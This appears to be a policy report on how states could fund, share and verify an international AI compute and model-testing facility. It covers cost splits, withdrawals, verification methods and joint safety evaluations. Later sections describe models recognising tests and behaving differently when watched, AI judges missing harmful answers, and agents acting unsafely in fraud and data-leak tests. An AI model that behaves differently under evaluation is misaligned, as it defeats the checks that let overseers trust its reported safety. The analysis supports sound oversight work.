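Accountants disagree about how long the hardware lasts. In 2025 Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its own estimate to five and a half. A chip can also keep working long after it has stopped being worth much. Suppose new chips do 30 percent more work per euro each year. After three years, a buyer could get the work of a €50,000 chip for

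50,000 / 1.3³ = €22,800,

and after five years for about €13,500.

This decline isn't guaranteed. The server prices quoted to the physicists roughly doubled in about a year during the AI boom, and a shortage like that keeps the value of old machines higher. A facility that spreads its purchases over several years depends less on any one year's prices.

The facility will fall behind the companies even if its own chips hold their value well. Its yearly budget is worth about $140 million, which was nearly 5 percent of the price of the leading cluster in 2025 and will be 0.7 percent in 2028, based on projections by Abecassis and colleagues. A testing laboratory can accept this because it spends most of its money on staff and can rent newer machines for a particular test.

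### Dividing the bill

In the earlier group of twelve, three large states each pay 20 percent and nine small states each pay about 4.4 percent. GDP-based shares would give the same split if each large economy were 4.5 times the size of each small one. The facility is worth €48 million a year to a large state and €10.7 million to a small one. The last two columns show which states could block the start.

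| Rule | Large state pays | Small state pays | Veto at a 75% trigger | Veto at an 85% trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | €10m | €10m | None | None |
| Shares by GDP | €24m | €5.3m | None | Three large states |
| GDP, with a 15% cap | €18m | €7.3m | None | None |
| Large host pays the first 10%, the rest by GDP | Host €33.6m, others €21.6m | €4.8m | Host | Three large states |

Equal shares give nobody a veto and make equal votes easy to defend. But the small states would pay €10 million for something worth €10.7 million, so a small rise in costs would drive them out.

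Contributions based on GDP reflect ability to pay and use public figures, but they leave the budget dependent on three governments. A cap, like the one GBIF uses, reduces that dependence. In this example, a 15 percent cap also removes the large states' veto at the 85 percent trigger. Each small state pays €2 million more, partly in return for greater independence from the large states.

Charging by use seems fairest for a computer, but it could discourage the best applicants. If researchers from a small state won 15 percent of the machine time, their government's bill would rise from €5.3 million to €18 million, and the ministry might tell them to stop applying. The operator also couldn't plan its income. A better version charges by use, averaged over three years, only for electricity and other costs that rise with use. For a testing laboratory that publishes its results, nobody can measure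 use. Charging by use also gives the heaviest user something like a veto, because it can threaten to take its work to a commercial supplier.

A host premium is reasonable because the host gets the jobs and most of the construction contracts. But the host's courts and police already have power over the building, and paying 28 percent of the budget would give the host financial power too. The members could ask for the premium as a single up-front contribution, such as land or a grid connection, so that the host has less to threaten them with later.

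The group could also buy computing time instead of machines. The EU is doing this with its AI gigafactories, which private consortia will build and run while public bodies jointly buy access time (EuroHPC JU, *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026). The operator then carries much of the risk that the chips lose value, but it will charge for that risk, and the group will have less control than if it owned the machines.

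### Money from companies and foundations

Companies already help pay for public work on AI safety. OpenAI gave about £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, a research fund run by Britain's AI Security Institute, and Microsoft also contributed, according to Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026). The fund now has over £27 million for 60 projects in eight countries. Its backers also include Canada's AI safety institute, Amazon's cloud business and Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, according to Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme*.

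OpenAI's share is about a fifth of the total. That does little harm in a fund that gives grants to outside researchers, but it would be much worse in a laboratory that tests OpenAI's models. A developer that paid 20 percent of the budget could do as much damage by leaving as a large state could, and it might leave just after a bad test result. Capping companies' combined contributions at 10 percent would limit the possible loss to €12 million, half of what one large state pays. The agreement should also bar donors from choosing tests or seeing other companies' results.

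Credits for using AI models should be counted carefully in the budget. Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab is to receive £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies set the price of those credits, so supplying them may cost much less than £200 million. A laboratory that tests models shouldn't count credits as income at all. It needs access to the models anyway, and counting that access as a donation would make its budget look larger without adding any money for salaries.

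Foundations have less at stake in a test result, though some of their founders made their money in technology and may still own shares. Their grants usually end after a few years, so they are better suited to start-up costs than to salaries for permanent staff.

### When a large contributor withdraws

Suppose the facility has been running for two years on GDP shares when one of the large states stops paying. The budget loses €24 million, and the other eleven can either accept a facility of €96 million or make up the difference. Making it up would cost each of them

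24 / 96 = 25 percent more.

The other large states would then pay €30 million each and the small ones about €6.7 million. They would still get more than they paid for, so they would have reason to pay. But their budgets for the year are already fixed, and some ministers will object to rewarding a state that broke its promise.

The alternative is worse than a cut of one-fifth, because the facility cannot quickly reduce some of its costs. If those costs, such as leases, security and hardware contracts, come to €60 million, the whole €24 million has to come out of the other €60 million, which means a 40 percent cut to the staff and projects that members see.

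If a second large state also left and the rest restored the full budget, the remaining large state would pay €40 million and the small ones €8.9 million each, only about a sixth less than the facility is worth to them. If the last large state left too, the nine small states would lose money by carrying on.

A reserve fund of €24 million would cover the first loss for one year before running out, allowing time to find a new member or shrink in an orderly way. Members could build up the fund over three years by paying 6.7 percent extra. However, a finance ministry may ask for a lower bill if it sees the reserve sitting unused.

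Multi-year pledges cost nothing and give earlier warning, since a state that does not plan to renew has to say so two or three years ahead. Some governments can make them with reasonable confidence. Britain promised its institute £240 million in the 2025 spending review, which covered several years. The US Congress normally votes money annually, so an American pledge for year three would be a forecast. A grant contract would make such a pledge enforceable.

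Prepayment is much stronger, because nobody has to enforce a payment that has already arrived. The EU uses it even though it can make binding law. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) amended the rules for EuroHPC, and its recitals call for member states to submit their funding commitments before the call for gigafactories opens. They also let states use money from the EU's pandemic recovery fund if they transfer it to EuroHPC fully and irrevocably by 31 August 2026. Other members must at least match any extra EU money for gigafactories. Matching encourages states to pledge, but it can double the damage from a withdrawal, since the EU could cut its own payment if a partner withdraws its money.

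Early commitments covered only part of the cost. The EU's AI gigafactory plan relies on up to €10 billion from the EU and national governments and €20 billion from private investors, according to Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026). Open Future and Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid*, both reported that only about €1 billion of EU money was firm when the call opened in July 2026. Much of the rest depends on the next EU budget.

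The twelve states could each deposit a year's contribution with the host before the start and then keep paying a year ahead. When a large state left, its final payment would cover its share for another twelve months. At 3 percent interest, paying €24 million a year early costs that state €720,000 a year. Prepaying five years would be too much, because the members would lose most of their leverage over a badly run facility and could lose their money if the host ran into trouble.

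The threat of losing access deters states from defaulting only at a members-only facility, where a large state that defaulted would save €24 million but lose computing time worth €48 million. Even there, closing a state's accounts won't deter a government that no longer wants the facility. But it frees a fifth of the machine time, which the operator can sell to help replace the unpaid contribution.

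For a shared computer, then, a year's prepayment combined with loss of access probably gives enough protection. A laboratory that makes its results public can't rely on loss of access, so its members also need the reserve.

### Pricing contributions in kind

A ministry may find it easier to contribute computing time on a national machine than cash. The members then have to agree on how much an hour of that time is worth. If each state calculates the value from its own accounts, the state with the least efficient computer gets the most credit per hour.

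A common reference cost avoids this. A €50,000 chip that lasts five years and is busy 80 percent of the time costs

50,000 / (5 × 8,760 × 0.8) = €1.43 an hour.

Including electricity and staff, €2 an hour is a reasonable round figure. If a small state wants to supply half of its €5.3 million contribution as computing time, it owes 1.33 million hours at that rate. If its chips do half the work of the reference chip, it owes twice as many. It gets credit for €2 an hour even if its own cost is €3.

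The reference cost has to change every year. If chips do 30 percent more work per euro, the price of the same work falls to €1.54 in the second year, and the state then owes 1.73 million hours. A pledge that fixed the number of hours for five years would lose value, so long pledges should state an amount in euros.

The members should credit computing time only if the resource body has asked for it and researchers could actually book it. Time that no project requested is no use to the facility, and neither are hours that the owner can cancel at short notice. The members also need to limit contributions in kind. The facility has to pay €60 million a year in cash for salaries, electricity and leases, so it could accept at most half its budget in other forms.

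The EU is stricter. Under the 2026 regulation's recitals, a state may voluntarily offer spare computing time on its AI factories or gigafactories to EuroHPC, but this doesn't count as a contribution in cash or in kind. This prevents spare time from inflating the budget, but gives states less reason to offer it.

Lending staff can also compromise the facility's independence, because a seconded expert who expects to return to their home ministry may hesitate to report a problem that embarrasses it. The facility can value each secondment at the salary it would pay for the same job, but it should avoid having most of its testers on loan from one government.

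### The Global Biodata Coalition

The Global Biodata Coalition, a group of research funders that want to keep open biological databases running, uses a non-binding contribution scale. Its *GBC Letter of Understanding* (2026), which the board revised in June 2026, makes contributions voluntary and has no legal force. Members nonetheless "together commit" to meet a rolling three-year budget that they agree on.

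The letter sets minimum contributions according to how much each funder spends on life science research.

| Annual research budget | Expected minimum contribution a year |
|---|---|
| $5 billion or more | $300,000 |
| $0.5 to 5 billion | $100,000 |
| Under $0.5 billion | $30,000 |

Bands are easy to run because a funder only has to report its approximate size, but small funders are expected to pay a larger share of their budgets. The expected payment is 0.006 percent of a $5 billion budget and 0.06 percent of a $50 million one. It also triples when a funder's budget grows from $4.9 billion to $5 billion. If the twelve states raised €120 million using the three-to-one ratio between the top two bands, each large state would pay €20 million and each small one €6.7 million. This split falls between pure GDP shares and the version with a 15 percent cap.

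Members can contribute help in kind instead of cash, such as office space or work on the website, if the board approves it in advance. The board can also invite members from regions it considers essential without expecting cash from them. Funders that can't pay yet may attend as observers without a vote, normally for two years, after which they have to join or leave. The board commissions an independent review every three years.

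Much of the stability comes from sources other than members' voluntary payments. A five-year European Commission grant funds the secretariat, and the payments top it up; according to the letter, members are building on that support. EMBL-EBI, a European bioinformatics institute, has hosted the secretariat since 1 January 2026, the day after the previous backer's support ended. The host's parent laboratory employs the staff, but they take direction from the coalition's board.

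The sums are tiny as well. Ten members in the middle band would provide $1 million a year, while the coalition estimates that the world's funders spend at least $600 million a year on the databases. The coalition coordinates that spending without collecting the money. This is good evidence that a voluntary contribution scale can help pay for an AI agreement's secretariat, but it gives little reason to expect that the same method would pay for chips.

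### What the UK-Canada memorandum delivered

Britain and Canada signed a memorandum on AI computing on 31 January 2024 (UK government, *UK-Canada cooperation in AI compute*, 2024). They agreed to explore ways of giving researchers and companies secure, affordable access to computing power, and to cooperate on energy use, research projects and training. The memorandum is not legally binding, "holds no financial obligations", and leaves resources and timing to be decided later.

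In May 2024 Britain and Canada made a more concrete promise in a separate agreement on AI safety. Britain's AI safety institute would share its priority access to the AI Research Resource, a set of public computers in Britain, with its Canadian counterpart for joint research, according to the UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024). No public record shows how many hours of computing time the Canadians received, if any.

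The first activity under the computing memorandum was a visit to Britain in July 2024, according to *Engaging with the Canadian AI community* (Somerville, 2025). Over four days, senior Canadian officials and researchers saw the Isambard-AI machine in Bristol and the Edinburgh site. They wanted to learn about procurement, access rules and energy, according to the UK government's *The AI Compute Connection*. British specialists spoke at a conference in Edmonton the following May.

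In November 2025, Edinburgh's supercomputing centre, EPCC, and the Digital Research Alliance of Canada signed a second memorandum. According to EPCC (2025), it covers user access, job scheduling, secure data and seats on each other's review panels, with a knowledge exchange programme in 2026. In the UK government press release *Stronger tech ties and international agreements on AI to modernise public services*, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the agreement "unlocks world-class computing power". The release itself describes a much more limited arrangement, in which experts share ideas about how to build and run computers.

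When a member of the British Parliament asked in June 2026 about progress with Canada, the minister named only one computing result, this partnership, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A renewed agreement on AI security followed in October. Computing is not among its three priorities, which are standards, information sharing and technical cooperation, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* (2026).

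After almost three years, the memorandum's only public results are visits, talks and another memorandum. No announcement mentions either country giving the other machine time or money under it. Neither government broke a promise, because the text committed them to no specific amount. The exchanges may still have been useful, since Canada was preparing to build its own supercomputer and Britain had recent experience of building one. In December 2025, Solomon said the Canadian machine would serve Canadian research first (Osman, 2025, *Canada's supercomputer is for Canadian research and development first, says AI minister*).

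Canada joined EuroHPC in October 2026. Its researchers and companies can now apply to use EuroHPC's JUPITER supercomputer, BetaKit reported. EuroHPC could offer this access because it already had machines, a budget and rules for dividing computing time.

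## Checking pledges, use and test results

If an agreement specifies amounts, which the British-Canadian memorandum did not, its members will want to check whether the pledges that count toward its trigger are real, whether the promised capacity arrived, whether researchers used it as agreed, and whether one state can rely on another's test results.

Most research on verifying AI agreements assumes that governments want to hide computers, because the agreement limits what they may do with them. A member of a shared facility is instead tempted to claim more machines than it has. Such overclaiming is much easier to check, since the other members can refuse to count any machine they haven't been shown.

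### Whether the pledges are real

Suppose a large state pledges its full €24 million share of the €120 million budget, but its parliament has approved only €15 million. One other large state and all nine small ones have also pledged. On paper the total is 80 percent, enough for a 75 percent trigger. If only approved money counts, the total is

20 + 12.5 + 40 = 72.5 percent,

and the facility cannot start yet.

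The auditor who certifies that the trigger has been met should ask for the budget line, with the year, the amount and any conditions. The auditor can list money that a parliament has not yet approved in a separate column that doesn't count toward the trigger. For the site, the auditor needs the signed hosting contract and should first check the clauses that let either side cancel and the date when the electricity supply begins.

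An engineer has to visit installed machines, compare their serial numbers with invoices, and run a standard job on all the chips at once. Satellite images are not enough because they can miss small sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a taxonomy of verification methods written for the Existential Risk Observatory, cites a program for spotting data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that. Ten megawatts powers about 10,000 H100 chips, while €120 million buys around 2,400. The state should also declare its other commitments, or it could pledge the same computer to both EuroHPC and the new facility.

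### Whether the capacity arrived

The physics grid's separate records of pledged, installed and used capacity are a good starting point, but much of the information in such records comes from the centres that supply the machines. The resource body can test them by submitting jobs of its own at random times, under ordinary project names so that the operator can't give them priority. If a tenth of the promised hours are missing, the chance that at least one of 20 such jobs fails to run is

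1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88 percent.

The jobs should be standard calculations with a known running time. If one takes 20 percent longer than expected, the chips may be slower than the state promised, or someone else may be using them too.

Researchers can provide a second record of use with almost no extra work. Each project can report the hours it received, and the secretariat can compare the total with the operator's log. Researchers will also usually report delays without being asked, for example if they booked 500 chips for March and got them in May.

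### What an operator can see

Checking how people use the machines is harder. An operator knows who opened each account, which project it belongs to, how many chips a job used and for how long. It can usually measure electricity use and network traffic as well. From the number of chips and the running time, it can estimate how much computing a job could have done. A thousand H100s running for 30 days at a realistic 40 percent of their peak speed perform

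1,000 × 2.6 million seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ = about 10²⁴ operations.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above that level. A facility with 2,400 such chips could reach it in 12 days, so the operators of even a modest shared computer might one day need to show that they comply with limits set by others.

The operator cannot tell from these figures what the job was for, because 10²⁴ operations could go into a language model or a climate simulation. Nor can the operator tell from a log that a researcher lent the account to a colleague abroad, or that one team split a large job between two countries' machines. Visiting the building afterwards doesn't help, because a calculation leaves no physical trace on a chip. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) contrasts this with nuclear inspections, in which inspectors can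 measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium.

Checking use of a shared facility mostly means comparing each log with the project that the resource body approved. If researchers with 50,000 chip-hours for a crop disease project request 1,000 chips for a month, which is 720,000 chip-hours, the operator should hold the job and ask why. If the answer is unconvincing, someone has to inspect the job itself, and the researchers lose some confidentiality. An inspector who reads the code may learn a company's methods. One who reruns part of the job also needs the data, which might be patient records. Rerunning a tenth of the job adds roughly 10 percent to the computing required.

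The facility can limit the damage by having its own staff inspect the job on the machine where it ran, and by keeping anyone seconded from a competitor or a rival government out of the inspection. Researchers should agree to these inspections in their account terms, which can be an ordinary contract under the host's law.

### Methods that only a restriction needs

Koopmanschap and Barten sort the policies in eight proposals for international AI agreements into three groups, by the problem each policy addresses. The first group is meant to prevent rule violations on monitored computers, the second to keep new chips from going to unmonitored sites, and the third to find hidden computers. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility, not legal or commercial obstacles.

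They consider the first two problems solvable with present technology, partly because inspectors could cut the power as a last resort and partly because few companies make advanced chips. Many details remain unresolved, including whether external sensors can monitor every chip model that lacks built-in security. The weak point is searching for hidden computers. A data centre with fewer than about 10,000 H100s looks much like any other commercial building, and even one with 10,000 to 100,000 might escape notice if a government actively conceals it. Of the 20.2 million AI chips in Epoch AI's count, researchers could trace 15.7 million to an owner, but had located the buildings for only 15 percent.

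| Method | Proposals that include it | Readiness | Use at a shared facility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks on customers | 2 of 8 | Routine for operators | Always |
| Reports of computing use | 5 of 8 | Routine, but purpose is hard to verify | Always |
| On-site inspectors | 7 of 8 | Possible now, with the state's consent | To confirm pledged machines |
| Rerunning declared jobs | 3 of 8 | Possible if the user supplies code and data | Rarely, after a warning sign |
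| Cryptographic proof of training | 4 of 8 | Unfinished | None at present |
| Register of chip locations | 7 of 8 | Possible because few firms make the chips | Only for pledged machines |
| Satellite search for hidden sites | 6 of 8 | Works above about 10 megawatts | None |

The last two columns partly reflect a judgement about what such a facility needs. Identity checks, the most useful tool for a shared computer, appear in just two of the eight proposals. A state that owns a large undeclared computer hasn't broken a sharing agreement, so nobody needs to look for it. Factory inspections and chips that a foreign authority can switch off are also unnecessary, and requiring them would probably deter governments that only wanted computing time for their universities.

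Better technology could eventually allow checks that reveal less confidential information. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse favour a secure processor beside each chip that would check the rules locally and block forbidden calculations. Ammann helped develop that design, so their confidence in it deserves some caution. They also discuss zero-knowledge proofs, which show cryptographically that a statement about an AI system is true without revealing anything else. In June 2025 they judged these too expensive for all but narrow uses.

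### Where joint tests diverged

Governments have tried three times to test the same models together, through the international network of AI institutes.

| | November 2024 | February 2025, language strand | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Unnamed models acting as agents |
| Tasks | School mathematics, reading, general knowledge in 14 languages | 699 prompts on five kinds of harm, in up to ten languages | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages; hacking |
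| Leaders | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Singapore | Singapore for fraud and leaks, United Kingdom for hacking |
| Other institutes that ran models | None documented | Japan and Australia, one language each | France, South Korea, Australia and the EU |

In the first exercise, three competent teams got different scores from the same model on the same test. Singapore's score on the mathematics problems was 89.9 percent and the American institute's was 96.4 percent, though both had shown the model the same eight worked examples. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported that the teams shared their code and logs and found that their programs differed in how they picked the answer out of the model's text and in how much they let it write. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2 percent.

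On the reading test, the American team scored the model at 82.7, Singapore's team at 77.5 and the British team at 73.3. The American team had told the model to reason step by step and had spent longer refining its instructions, so its score was closer to the model's best performance. Nobody needed to correct the gap, but a government that saw only the three scores might have suspected one of the others of incompetence or bad faith.

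In the second exercise, disagreement arose in marking the model's answers rather than in running the model. Nine institutes (Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom) translated prompts or marked responses, and a separate AI model also marked the responses. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI judge's marks differed from the human marks on 18.9 percent of the Japanese responses and 15 percent of the Telugu ones. Often a response opened with a warning and then gave harmful help, and the AI judge detected only the warning.

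The Japanese team's figures are more worrying than those averages. People found 81 of one model's 400 responses unacceptable, and the judge caught 41 of those 81. For the other model, it caught 11 of 30 unacceptable responses. It never rejected a response that people had accepted, so all its mistakes made the models look safer.

People also disagreed with one another. A French and an English annotator read similar answers about defeating copyright protection, and only the French annotator thought the answer was detailed enough to act on. Canada's team pointed out that a prompt about T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested for misuse under Canadian law, because the copyright had expired there in 2016. Debugging won't remove such differences, so members have to decide whose law and whose standards a test applies before they run it.

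The third exercise had the same nine participants and tested agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one agent behaved safely in about 46 percent of fraud and data-leak tasks and the other in 23 percent. Two AI judges disagreed with people more often than the judge had in the earlier exercise, by 15 to 36 percent for one and 23 to 41 percent for the other, depending on the language. Some disagreements were about whether a task was malicious. Others were about agents that began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, which people marked as a failure and some judges as a pass.

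In the hacking tests, the British, Australian and EU teams varied one setting at a time. Rewording the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools had no significant effect, while more randomness in the output made one of the two models worse. Chance also had a large effect, which matters more for anyone checking a result. On 45 of 79 tasks, one model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. A second institute that tries such a task once and fails learns very little. Seah and colleagues found that uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

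Test results can also differ because samples are small. The fraud and leak tests had 156 tasks in each language. If two honest institutes each drew 156 tasks at random from a larger pool, and the true pass rate was 46 percent, their results could differ by 11 percentage points by chance. Treating every such gap as a breach would lead to false accusations against honest members.

The institutes' roles also limit what the exercises can prove. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reviewed what each of the ten members had done and found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three exercises. Kenya wrote new fraud tasks for the 2025 exercise, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring tools. The AI judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues can't tell whether Kenya and Canada chose their roles, and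 they don't claim that the division of work caused the scoring errors. They recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work. That seems right for a shared facility, because a member that only marks answers has to trust whoever produced them.

The network appears to have published no later joint exercise by November 2026, but two members, Singapore and South Korea, have continued on their own. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes how they agreed on 12 routine office and customer-service tasks, then each built its own test environment, partly to see whether that changed the findings. None of the three agents they tested completed every task both correctly and safely. To reduce disagreements over marking, the two countries' institutes replaced general criteria with narrow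 ones, such as whether the agent had put a password-like key in an email.

### A procedure for trusting a result

In July 2026 the network, now called NAAIMES, turned some of this experience into guidance. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that evaluators keep complete logs of the model's answers and the judge's marks, and record the model version, the company serving it, the code and every setting. It also advises them to tune their instructions on one set of questions and report results from another, and to compare AI judges with people on a representative sample. This comparison would have exposed the problem in the Japanese results.

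A provider may serve a weakened version of a model, for instance one compressed to save money, so the guidance advises evaluators to compare a few early results with published scores and investigate large gaps. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and the network has no complete remedy for that. It asks evaluators to report when a model mentions that it is being tested, though a model can recognise a test without saying so.

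These recommendations cover tests that a computer can mark, mostly of what a model can do. The network left out tests of agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and studies of whether a model helps people do something dangerous. A shared laboratory would spend much of its time on those, so it can't rely on the document alone for its testing rules.

An agreement could still build a testing procedure on this. The institute running a test would first deposit its plan with the secretariat, including what counts as a pass. It would run the test several times and keep the full logs. A second institute, chosen by lot, would rerun a random tenth of the tasks with its own staff and have people mark a sample of the answers. If the results differed by more than chance would explain, the two institutes would examine the code together, as the Americans and Singaporeans did, before anyone drew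 conclusions about honesty. The published result would carry a label showing whether a second institute had reproduced it.

### Models that only the developer can open

The first two exercises used models with weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that anyone could download, so any institute with enough computing power could repeat the tests. A company keeps an unreleased model on its own servers and decides who may use it, for how long and in what form. The company isn't a party to an agreement between states, so a promise among eight ministers to test its next model jointly doesn't give their staff access to it.

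A state can require access by law, but it can enforce that law mainly against companies that operate on its territory. The other members depend on contracts, and a contract that keeps the logs within a single institute rules out the procedure above. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) reported that the American and British institutes shared results from tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. Their tests were separate and complementary, so they covered more but couldn't confirm each other's results as repeating the same test could.

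Secure evaluation infrastructure could help with verification. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes an ideal of "double-blindness". Evaluators could not copy the model's weights, which protects the company's property, and the developer could not see exactly which tests they ran, which stops it from preparing the model for them. Casper and Mindermann consider such systems possible but report that those in use lag behind what engineers could build. Researchers still have to work out how much access each kind of test requires.

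Double-blind testing would not solve the problem of models that recognise tests. The same consensus report cites the testing company Apollo Research, which found so much test awareness in Claude 4.6 that it concluded its tests couldn't provide reliable evidence of how the model would really behave. A second institute that repeated the test would probably get the same misleading result.

Until better systems exist, members can ask for permission in each access contract to have a second institute observe or repeat part of the test, and to deposit a sealed copy of the results with the secretariat. Once the company releases the model, other members can run the same tests and open the sealed copy to compare. This comparison comes too late to influence the release, and the company may have changed the model in the meantime, but an institute that knows others will check its work has good reason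 to be careful.

### When a check fails

Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyze what happens after someone detects a violation. Members of a shared facility have no court to turn to, so they have to respond themselves, and many failures to comply will be innocent.

The first response should be a second check. Suppose the resource body checks each of twelve members four times a year, and 5 percent of checks wrongly find a fault. That produces

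12 × 4 × 0.05 = 2.4 false alarms a year.

If a finding counts only after two independent checks agree, false alarms fall to 0.12 a year, or about one every eight years. The state should also have a few weeks to explain itself. Singapore's first mathematics score, for example, would have failed a check because of a fault in the program.

After that, the resource body can publish the shortfall with the state's explanation. Publishing takes little effort and doesn't require a vote. It works best where users can put pressure on their own ministry, as physicists do, and is least effective when the government doesn't mind being embarrassed.

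Loss of access is a stronger penalty when only members can use the computer. For example, a small state that owes €2.67 million of its contribution in computing time and delivers only 80 percent saves about €530,000. Access is worth €10.7 million a year to it, so a three-month suspension would cost it almost €2.7 million. On average, cheating would cost the state more than it saves if the chance of being caught is above 20 percent, which 20 random test jobs should easily achieve. But a suspension also punishes researchers who did nothing wrong. A gentler rule would automatically cut a state's machine time by the same percentage as its shortfall, so nobody would have to decide whether the shortfall was deliberate.

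A laboratory that publishes its results can suspend a member's vote, as GBIF does, or the member's access to confidential findings. If an individual researcher misuses a shared computer, the operator should close that person's account without changing the state's membership. An unreliable test result should be corrected publicly, and perhaps a second institute should repeat the responsible team's work for a year.

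Exclusion makes sense for a state that forged its records or leaked confidential results. The accused state should have no vote on its exclusion, and the others might require a two-thirds majority. But expelling a large contributor would cost the facility €24 million a year, so members will probably be stricter with small contributors unless the agreement fixes the penalties in advance.

### Whether openness is enough

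Many officials who work on testing rely on openness. The network's members agreed in 2025 that evaluators should explain their methods fully enough for others to repeat the work, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Openness is probably enough for shared computing time, because any shortfall leaves researchers waiting, and they have both the strongest interest in it and a good chance of noticing it. Adding inspectors and penalties might mainly lead states to pledge less.

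The opposing worry is that checks without consequences create false confidence. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse argue that an international deal on developing AI will succeed only if every party can verify that the others are complying. They have in mind rivals such as the United States and China, since one side's secret training run could endanger the other. A member that fails to deliver a thousand pledged hours of computing time endangers nobody, so their argument has little bearing on pledges.

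It matters much more for test results. If an institute wrongly reports that a model can't help with a cyberattack, no user is left waiting, and other governments may relax their precautions. Openness is also hardest to achieve for test results. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that Canada's institute argues for maximum transparency but would still withhold details such as test questions on chemical or biological weapons. Only another member with clearance can then repeat the tests that matter most.

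A shared facility can therefore check hours of use fairly loosely and spend most of its checking budget on having a second team repeat dangerous-capability tests. It should also report how many tests it repeated each year. Governments that rely on the results need to know if that number falls to zero because developers refused access or staff were busy.
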